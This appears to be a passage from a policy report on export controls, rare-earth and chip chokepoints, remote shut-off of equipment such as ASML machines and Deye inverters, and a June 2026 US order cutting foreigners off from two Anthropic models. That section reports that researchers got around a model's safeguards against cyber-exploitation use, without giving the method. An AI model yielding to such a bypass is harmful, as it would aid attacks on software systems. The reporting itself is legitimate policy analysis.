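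The October 2025 rules were much broader. They added five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing equipment and technology, industrial diamonds and some battery materials. One of the notices also covered foreign-made goods. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other rare-earth products to a third country if Chinese material made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the company had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology. For example, a German magnet maker could have needed China's permission to sell a $100 magnet to an American customer because the magnet contained ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

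China's rules copied the structure of American export controls. The threshold for Chinese material corresponds to the American rule on controlled content, and the clause on Chinese technology to the foreign direct product rule. China also said it would consider case by case any exports for making advanced chips, including logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. China would have had no police in Germany to enforce the rules, but a magnet maker there that ignored them could have lost its supply of Chinese material, just as TSMC could have lost its American machines.

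The foreign-goods rule is untested. Its main provisions were due to begin on 1 December 2025, but after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended all the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving details, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The extension covers six notices, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). The April licences for seven elements remain compulsory.

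China has treated other metals similarly. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which all have uses in chips or weapons. That ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but a separate ban on supplying the American military still applies (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). The original suspensions lasted a year, but the extensions last only two months, which gives foreign manufacturers time to order extra stock but not to build a refinery.

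### Whether the two chokepoints deter each other

The events of 2025 suggest that chips and rare earths give the United States and China bargaining power over each other, but not the protection that nuclear weapons are supposed to provide. In late May, while magnets were still scarce, the US government told the companies that dominate chip-design software to stop supplying China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences.

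A similar exchange began at the end of September, when BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Ten days later China announced its October controls, and Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. After the summit, China suspended its new controls and the United States suspended the ownership rule, both for a year.

The other side's chokepoint did not prevent the first move in either case. Each government used its own chokepoint, suffered or expected serious harm, and then agreed to stop. This is closer to an exchange of hostages than to deterrence. The experience may have made both governments more careful, and the United States decided to allow sales of the H200 to China a few weeks after the truce. But Nvidia had lobbied for months to sell its chips there, so the rare-earth threat does not fully explain the decision.

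Events in November 2026 suggest that the United States can still adopt smaller chip restrictions without China reimposing its export controls. China extended its suspension of rare earth controls on 9 November. A week later BIS restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, but China still extended its suspension for gallium and the other metals on 24 November. The Chinese government may have thought the rule too limited to justify a response, or may have wanted to protect the wider trade negotiations described in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The three chip bills in the American defence bill will be a harder test of China's restraint, particularly the MATCH Act, which threatens the supply of equipment that Chinese foundries need.

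China can do harm much faster by withholding rare earths than the United States can by banning sales of new AI chips. Factories keep limited stocks of magnets, and one missing part can stop an entire assembly line, as Ford found the month after the April rule. A chip ban leaves the installed chips running. China also gives up little income when it withholds rare earths, because the whole market is small, while Nvidia alone was losing billions of dollars in Chinese sales.

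Operating licences would reverse this order. With 30-day licences, the United States could stop every licensed chip in China before most car factories had run out of magnets. This prospect gives China a strong reason to keep such chips out, and if it refused to buy them, the threat of disabling them would not deter it. China's import policy has already limited how many chips the United States could affect.

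Finding substitutes will take both sides years. Japan began looking for other sources of rare earths after China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010, and it took about a decade to reduce China's share of its imports from around 90 to around 60 percent. The American producer MP Materials, in which the US Defense Department agreed to invest in July 2025, planned to open its second magnet factory in 2028. But the chemistry is well known and the quantities are small, so a government willing to pay above the market price can eventually replace Chinese supplies. China, by contrast, has to catch up with American chips that keep improving. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell.

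The balance is temporary because the United States will fear a rare-earth cut-off less as new refineries open, and China will need American chips less as Huawei's output grows. Whichever country becomes independent first will have less reason for restraint, and the other may be tempted to use its chokepoint while it still works.

Most smaller states have nothing comparable to withhold. Thailand and Singapore need American chips, but the United States could replace most of what it buys from them, and it has threatened import restrictions on countries that help Chinese companies get around its rules. Malaysia is somewhat better placed because it has one of the few large rare-earth refineries outside China. But closing the refinery would hurt Japan and other buyers that had done nothing to Malaysia, and Malaysia would still depend on the American market for far more of its exports.

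The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control chokepoints, but they depend on the United States for technology and, in different ways, for their defence, so openly threatening to use them would be dangerous. Few countries besides China have a home market big enough to keep a chip designer like Huawei in business while it tries to catch up. Countries without one could buy from Huawei, but the company cannot yet meet demand in China, and its chips would leave them dependent on China.

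## Equipment that its maker can stop or stop supporting

Operating licences for AI chips exist only as designs, but the makers of some other machines can already stop equipment they have sold, or let it fail by withholding parts and updates. ASML is the most important of these makers for AI, because TSMC prints the most advanced AI chips with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Fighter jets, Bitcoin-mining computers and solar inverters have raised similar worries.

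### The reported shut-off in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times version, two of these people said American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had assured Dutch officials, at a meeting about the threat, that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion.

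An EUV machine is about the size of a city bus and needs regular servicing and updates. The sources said ASML could force a shut-off as part of that work, but the published account does not explain how, and The Register also found it unclear how ASML could remotely disable equipment inside a Taiwanese factory. A command that only switched a machine off would delay an invader until somebody found a way to switch it on again, while one that erased the control software could put the machine out of use for much longer.

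ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment on the report, and the White House and two US departments did not respond. ASML told The Register only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, came closest to officially confirming the report. When a lawmaker asked him about it, he answered that "it can be done", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). But Wu was speaking about any machinery connected to the internet, and did not say that ASML had built or tested a remote shut-off. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". Liu's statement would be true if ASML could shut off the machines remotely, but also if the factory only lost its foreign supplies.

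The report is credible because several people gave consistent accounts and it refers to a specific meeting with the Dutch government. But it is still an allegation about a function that nobody is known to have used.

A TSMC executive said that month that the company made 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators, so disabling its EUV machines would stop nearly all new supply, including Nvidia's. A government might accept that loss to keep the factories from an invader, but the same threat would hardly be believable in a trade dispute with Taiwan.

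### Why withheld service may be enough

An invading army could cut the factory's outside connections before a stop command arrived, or the connections might fail in the fighting. Withholding service would still work because, like an expiring chip licence, it doesn't require a command to reach the equipment.

Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC does some routine maintenance under a joint service contract that gives its engineers access to the machines' systems. Those engineers could probably keep the machines running somewhat longer than an occupier could, but they would still need parts that only ASML and its suppliers make.

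Suppose a country has 300 lithography machines, each of which needs one irreplaceable part a year, and the replacement dates are spread evenly. The owners have 150 of the parts in storage. If the maker stops deliveries, this stock lasts six months, and all 300 machines keep working. After that, 25 machines stop every month:

| Time since deliveries stopped | Machines still running |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 300 |
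| 9 months | 225 |
| 12 months | 150 |
| 18 months | 0 |

Every additional 25 parts in storage would keep the machines running at full capacity for another month. The owners could also take parts from stopped machines or learn to make the part themselves. Real machines would fail less predictably, and many would produce more defective chips before they stopped. But the example shows why withholding service works more slowly than using an off switch, and why a determined buyer can prepare for it more easily.

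### Ending service for machines in China

China has no officially supplied EUV machines, because the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale in 2019 under American pressure. Chinese factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 are thought to be in use. Engineers can make advanced chips with this older equipment by exposing each wafer several times, though this costs more and produces more waste. Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on this method, so withdrawing service from the machines would reduce the supply of those chips.

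The Netherlands already has legal control over much of that service. According to *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Klever, 2024), the then trade minister's answers to parliament, Dutch export licences cover specially designed parts, software and technology as well as whole machines. The rule has applied to the more advanced equipment since September 2023, and the government extended it to older lithography machines a year later. Officials judge each application separately, and Klever stressed that requiring a licence did not mean refusing one. But the government can let an installed machine deteriorate by refusing licences for its parts.

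The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act; U.S. Congress, 2026), as introduced in April, would push the Netherlands to block the servicing of covered items at certain Chinese factories. The American government would first ask allied supplier countries to adopt its restrictions. If they had not done so within 150 days, or 240 with a single extension, the United States would impose the controls itself. It would require a licence for any such servicing and would refuse to grant one.

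Servicing in this version includes repairs, training, troubleshooting and "updating software or firmware", whether in person or remotely. ASML would therefore need American permission to send an update from the Netherlands to a Dutch-made machine in Shanghai. The bill covers foreign products that contain any controlled American content or chips presumably made with American technology, which would include almost any modern machine. It would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate, including the existing plants of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

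ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the servicing clause the critical part of the bill. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says, without giving a source, that factories without ASML's maintenance would get fewer working chips from each wafer within 12 to 18 months. The same article reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales alone would come too late to slow them much.

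Critics reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has similarly argued that limits on sales would only lead Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reported. ASML has an obvious interest in saying this, but South Korea's recovery from the Japanese chemical controls shows that the danger is real. The estimates of a few years and the prediction of Chinese copying could both be right, because service could fail soon enough to disrupt Huawei's production and still give Chinese toolmakers their first captive customers.

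### What the bill now says

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In June its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the defence bill. The amendment gave allies 240 days instead of 150. It still required licences for servicing, but no longer required officials to refuse them all. It also required officials to review which machines were real chokepoints, whereas the April bill automatically covered every immersion DUV machine, the type that prints through a thin layer of water to produce finer patterns.

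In early December, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The final House text of the defence bill nevertheless included it.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this latest version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports to China of several advanced tools that it can currently buy. His description covers new tools and leaves open what would happen to servicing. As of 9 December the MATCH Act was not law, and ASML could still service machines in China where it had the required Dutch licences.

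### The Dutch position

The Dutch government objects to American law applying to Dutch exports, not to restricting Chinese chipmaking as such. In May 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns and had imposed its own controls. European rules treat all countries alike in principle and require officials to consider each application on its merits, while the MATCH Act names countries and presumes refusal.

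Members of parliament also asked whether a ban on servicing would force ASML to break its contracts. In his June answers, Sjoerdsma (2026) acknowledged that companies might no longer be able to support machines they had already delivered, but gave no estimate of the legal risk. He said European law offered several ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but declined to say whether the Netherlands would use one.

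Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that lets China take countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them. Under the decree, China is also drawing up a list of organisations that help to enforce such laws. ASML could therefore face American penalties for servicing a machine in Shanghai and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

The cost to ASML is disputed. IO+ puts the usual estimate of its service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, roughly 3 to 4 percent of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. His estimate must include more than lost maintenance fees, presumably lost sales as well, since customers would not buy expensive machines that nobody was allowed to repair. The loss from a decision made in Washington would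 fall mainly on a Dutch company.

Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. The Netherlands has some support there and in Brussels, and the delays and softer wording suggest that allied objections have had an effect. But the Dutch government has so far relied on persuasion. Refusing to supply EUV machines to American allies would harm ASML's customers TSMC and Samsung long before it put pressure on Congress.

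### Who would give the order

No government or company has publicly said who would decide to shut down TSMC's machines. The published report attributes the technical ability to ASML and TSMC, but that does not establish who has the authority to order a shutdown.

ASML would be the natural choice to disable the machines if the command had to come from the maker's systems. TSMC has the machines and could disable them without ASML, if only by damaging them. Taiwan's government has legal authority over TSMC, but no comparable authority over ASML's engineers in the Netherlands. Taiwan's army would know best whether an invasion had begun.

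The Dutch government can control exports of ASML's parts, software and technology, so it could stop support for a factory under occupation. Licence rules allow a minister to forbid an update, but they are a poor basis for ordering a company to send a shut-off command. For that, the government would probably need ASML's cooperation or a separate emergency power.

The United States would have to act through the other governments, or through American parts. The June version of the MATCH Act suggests restricting the use of essential components already under American jurisdiction, and gives deep ultraviolet light sources as an example. ASML makes these at its subsidiary Cymer in California. The American government could use that supply to pressure ASML, as it used American software and machines to pressure TSMC in 2020. It could not send a shut-off command itself unless somebody gave it access.

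The two companies and three governments might disagree about almost everything until an invasion began. If ASML disabled the machines on a false alarm, it would cripple Taiwan's economy and cut off the world's supply of AI chips. If everyone waited for certainty, ASML might already have lost its connection to the machines. Taiwan would have strong reasons to wait, while an American government worried about China capturing the factories might want to act sooner. China could also threaten the Netherlands to keep it from acting.

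A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how carefully the Dutch government guards its authority. Bloomberg had reported that American officials told ASML they were concerned China might have an EUV machine. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, replied that Dutch authorities decide on enforcement using Dutch law, objective facts and their own assessment of the risk, and that they had no grounds to act at that point. If a machine did turn up in China, the same question would arise in peacetime. ASML might be able to disable the machine, but the Dutch and American governments might disagree about whether the evidence was good enough.

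### The F-35 fighter

Allies of the United States had a similar worry about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many of them fly. Rumours of a secret kill switch spread in early 2025, around the time the United States temporarily withheld intelligence and weapons from Ukraine. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was none. Kellerman also concludes that none exists, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

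The buyers still depend on the United States to keep the aircraft useful. Kellerman quotes a Wired article by Farrell and Newman, in which a former American defence official describes a "kill chain" that is "essentially controlled by the United States". The jets need constant maintenance and software updates, and use American intelligence for mapping and targeting. The official said the United States could block or turn off this support.

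A jet without updates would still take off, but its pilot would gradually lose the ability to recognise new enemy radars, because the aircraft identifies them from data files that specialists have to keep current. Some allies help to prepare their own files, which reduces their dependence but does not end it. Spare parts would also run down, and more quickly if the country flew more often. A cut-off would therefore do more harm to a country at war than to one at peace, which flies less and faces no new radars.

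In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system and did not deliver the F-35s that Turkey had ordered. This was a refusal to supply, and Turkey had no operational F-35s at home to disable. The case shows that a government, not the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, makes such decisions, and that NATO membership does not prevent them.

### Bitmain's mining computers

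In April 2017, an anonymous website revealed that the Chinese company Bitmain had built a remote stop function into several models of its Bitcoin mining machines. Miners use specialised computers to compete to add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, and Bitmain made most of these computers. The firmware of the affected models contacted a company server every 1 to 11 minutes and sent it details that identified the machine. If the server replied "false", the machine stopped mining. The website called the function Antbleed, after Bitmain's Antminer computers.

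By one estimate, up to 70 percent of Bitcoin's computing power was exposed to remote shutdown. That figure was based on Bitmain's share of the equipment, but some machines ran other firmware or could not reach the server that could stop them. If 70 percent had stopped at once, the remaining machines would have taken about 33 minutes to find each block instead of the usual 10 (10 / 0.3 ≈ 33), until the network made blocks easier to find.

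The machine also did not check that the reply came from Bitmain, so an attacker who redirected its internet traffic could have stopped it too. Nvidia's warning that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers applies more to this design than to the signed licences in the later proposals for AI chips.

Bitmain said the feature was meant to let owners shut down machines that thieves or dishonest hosting companies had taken. It said it had never finished the feature and had not intended to use it without the owners' permission. Within days it published new firmware without the feature, and owners could protect themselves sooner by blocking the server's address. Bitmain's explanation is plausible, since theft from remote mining sites was a real problem, and nobody has shown that the company used the feature. But Bitmain also mined Bitcoin and could have profited by stopping competitors' machines,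 so owners had good reason to want the feature removed whatever its purpose.

Suspicion of Bitmain continued long after the 2017 update removed the code. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had been investigating whether the company's machines could be used for spying or to disrupt the American power grid. Bitmain denied that it could control them from China. If many mining computers stopped suddenly, they could cause problems for a grid, because each large site uses as much electricity as a town. The investigation is evidence of official concern, but it does not show that a stop function survived the update.

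### Deye's solar inverters

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. The affected inverters displayed a message that they were not allowed in the country where they were installed, with an instruction to contact the seller. Reports came from the United States and a few other countries, and there is no reliable count of the devices affected.

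Deye said an automatic authorisation check had caused the shutdowns. It said sellers had taken the inverters to markets for which it had not approved them, including the United States, where they lacked the usual safety certification. Others pointed to a commercial dispute with Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own brand and stood to lose customers to cheaper imports. Sol-Ark said it had no control over inverters that did not carry its brand. In May 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that the inverters had been disabled from China and presented this as an example of foreign influence over electricity supplies.

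These explanations overlap. Deye may have used a regional lock to protect Sol-Ark's market, and it could have activated the lock from China. It is less clear whether each inverter acted on a rule already in its software or on a new command. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government was involved, and the message on the screens looks much more like a company enforcing its sales territories than an attack on a power grid. Under any of these explanations, the owners had bought working equipment that stopped because of its maker's rule. Some may not have known that their seller lacked Deye's approval.

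### Disclosure, use and control

| Equipment | What buyers could know | Known use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines | Unnamed sources reported a shut-off, which ASML has not confirmed | None | Not public |
| ASML's DUV machines in China | Dutch rules openly require licences for parts and software | Licences required; a wider cut-off proposed | The Netherlands, under American pressure |
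| F-35 | Dependence on American support is public; no switch proven | No known remote shutdown | United States |
| Bitmain's computers | Published code contained the stop function, but the company had not explained it to buyers | None | Bitmain |
| Deye's inverters | Some owners apparently learned of the lock when it acted | Shutdowns in November 2024 | Deye, as far as is known |

The only confirmed remote shutdown involved fairly cheap equipment and a dispute over where it could be sold. Deye risked much less by stopping inverters from unapproved sellers than ASML would by stopping its largest customer's machines, and this lower risk probably made the function easier to use. The precedent is worrying for small buyers of AI chips, because a supplier could also lose their business without much harm.

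Disclosure helps most when the buyer can act on it. Bitcoin miners blocked Bitmain's server as soon as they knew its address. F-35 buyers have known about their dependence for years. They can stock parts or train their own specialists, but they cannot quickly replace the whole support system. Chinese chipmakers knew that ASML might have to stop servicing their machines, and bought more machines while they could.

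A dependent state can take only limited reassurance from the fact that a company made the decision. China has authority over Bitmain and Deye, as the United States has over Nvidia, and either government could order a company to use a function that the company had built to prevent theft or enforce sales territories. The owner of a stopped machine might have no way of knowing whether the company or its government had made the decision.

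## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Unlike the shutdown of Deye's inverters, this cut-off came openly from a government and affected every country at once.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

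Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive called the treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that the White House then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

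The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models kept working.

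According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government and Amazon could check it. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. The danger was probably smaller than the government first believed.

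### How access returned

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. In practice these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that his letter mentioned no change for Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. In return, the company promised to search for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

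| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | Selected organisations |
| Night of 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved American organisations |

Foreign defenders waited longest for access. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until around September. It did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The American order explains only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating the terms.

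### The legal basis and its critics

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

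The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a weak basis for the order because the order also cut off hospitals in Britain.

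It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A foreign user sends a question to a server and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay where they are. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS clearly had that power.

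Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. Access might transfer some of the technology, because a foreign developer could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. But American rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without a licence, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

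Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, while the Harvard article called it "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which left the question of authority open.

The procedure was also unusual. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Officials from several departments have to vote to put even one foreign company on the Entity List, whereas Lutnick could cut off every foreigner from the models with a letter. Kessler added that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

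### What would be different with chips

Anthropic could withdraw its models in an evening because they ran on servers under its control. If the United States had banned sales of AI chips instead, the chips already abroad would have kept running. In the earlier example of a country with 100,000 chips that each last five years, about 1,000 would wear out without being replaced in the 18 days that the models were offline. Refusing to renew 30-day operating licences would stop 60,000 in the same period.

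The June order probably did less harm than its scope suggests. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on competitors such as OpenAI. A data centre whose chips stopped working would have no similar fallback, because it would lose every model it ran, including those developed in its own country.

The government's method would carry over to chips more directly. If Nvidia held the signing keys for operating licences, BIS could send it a private letter forbidding renewals for a particular country, and Nvidia would probably comply while disputing the order, as Anthropic did. The legal case might be stronger, because a renewal is a file Nvidia would send to a machine abroad, which looks more like an export than a model's answer to a question does.

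Chip licences would also remove a restraint on the government that existed in June. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so its American customers lost access too. Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign competitors would gain, though The Next Web notes that this was analysis, not an official explanation. With licences, the United States could stop the chips in one country without affecting those at home. American users would have little reason to complain, and the foreign government might have to wait much longer for a reversal.

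### Allies ask for a trusted-partner channel

European politicians from across the political spectrum reacted similarly. In France, the right-wing leader Jordan Bardella called the suspension a reminder that AI was a question of national sovereignty, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, described "a digital colony of the U.S." The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

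Christakis disagrees with the many Europeans who called the order a kill switch aimed at Europe, because officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, Americans included. No American law clearly lets the government recall an AI model as it can recall a drug. Export control was the quickest tool available, and it works by treating foreigners differently from Americans. His explanation fits the evidence better than a plot against Europe, particularly since the United States asked its allies for no concessions. He still criticises the order for treating a French engineer who protects a power grid as a greater risk than an American criminal. Whatever the motive, the allies lost the models without consultation or warning.

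G7 leaders began a summit in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several member countries asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to the most advanced American models. They argued that this access would help them defend themselves against rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory and said nothing had been agreed. President Macron expected progress on wider access, according to Euronext's *Macron says he expects progress*, but ENISA later obtained access through its own negotiations with Anthropic.

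A trusted-partner scheme would make a sudden cut-off less likely for the countries on its list. It would also give the United States new leverage, because the US could threaten to remove a country from the list.

### The prosecutor's email

A smaller cut-off a year earlier had already alarmed European governments. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email and had moved to a Swiss provider.

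Microsoft has changed its account of what happened. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, as heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported. In February 2026 another executive, Hugh Milward, told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft later asked the committee to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. News reports had indicated that Microsoft warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service entirely.

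If those reports are right, Smith's statement could be literally true, since the court itself would have disconnected Khan to save everyone else's email. As in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, the threat alone would have been enough to make the court act. Although the sanctions named only Khan, the court had to help enforce them because it depended on Microsoft. Khan could replace his email account fairly easily, but the court would have found it much harder to replace all its American software.

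Banks face similar pressure. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the US Treasury proposed in February 2026 to bar American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The day after the proposal, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never completed the measure.

### Cutting off a service and taking its data

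Chavez separates two American powers that European politicians often treat as one. The United States can use sanctions or export controls to make a company cut off a foreign customer. It can also compel the company to hand over the customer's data or help with surveillance. The CLOUD Act, for example, covers data that an American company controls abroad. Microsoft disclosed that in the second half of 2025 it had given the government content belonging to a European business customer.

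Customers need different protections against data demands and cut-offs. If a customer encrypts its data and keeps the only key, the company can hand over only scrambled files. Encryption protects less well while a service is processing the data, and it does not keep the service running. American cloud companies try to protect customers against a cut-off with local staff, separate management and contracts in which they promise to challenge an order. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but a sanctions order overrides any contract.

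Chavez concludes that only the United States government can limit these powers, and only by binding itself. It has done this before. After a newspaper revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was collecting European data from SWIFT, the United States accepted European oversight of its requests. It has also stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals. But a president can easily revoke a predecessor's executive order, so he wants Congress eventually to put the limits into law.

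His proposed rules would protect allies and trusted partners that meet security commitments of their own, and would focus on public services, health care and critical infrastructure. The United States could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally have to state its legal authority, warn the partner and give it time to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for narrowly defined emergencies. Before a full cut-off, officials would have to try milder measures, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. AI systems behind essential public services would keep running even during a full cut-off. Existing rules, by contrast, let the government revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

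The rules might not have prevented the June order, since officials could have called the jailbreak a serious security breach and used the emergency procedure. But the rules would have made the order's breadth harder to defend. Chavez would require the government to choose the narrowest restriction that meets its concern, so officials would have had to explain why approved cyber defenders in allied countries could not keep access to Mythos 5. For chips with operating licences, the continuity rule would matter most, because it would forbid the United States from stopping the hardware in another country's hospitals, even during a genuine dispute with that country's government.

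### Europe's case for ownership rules

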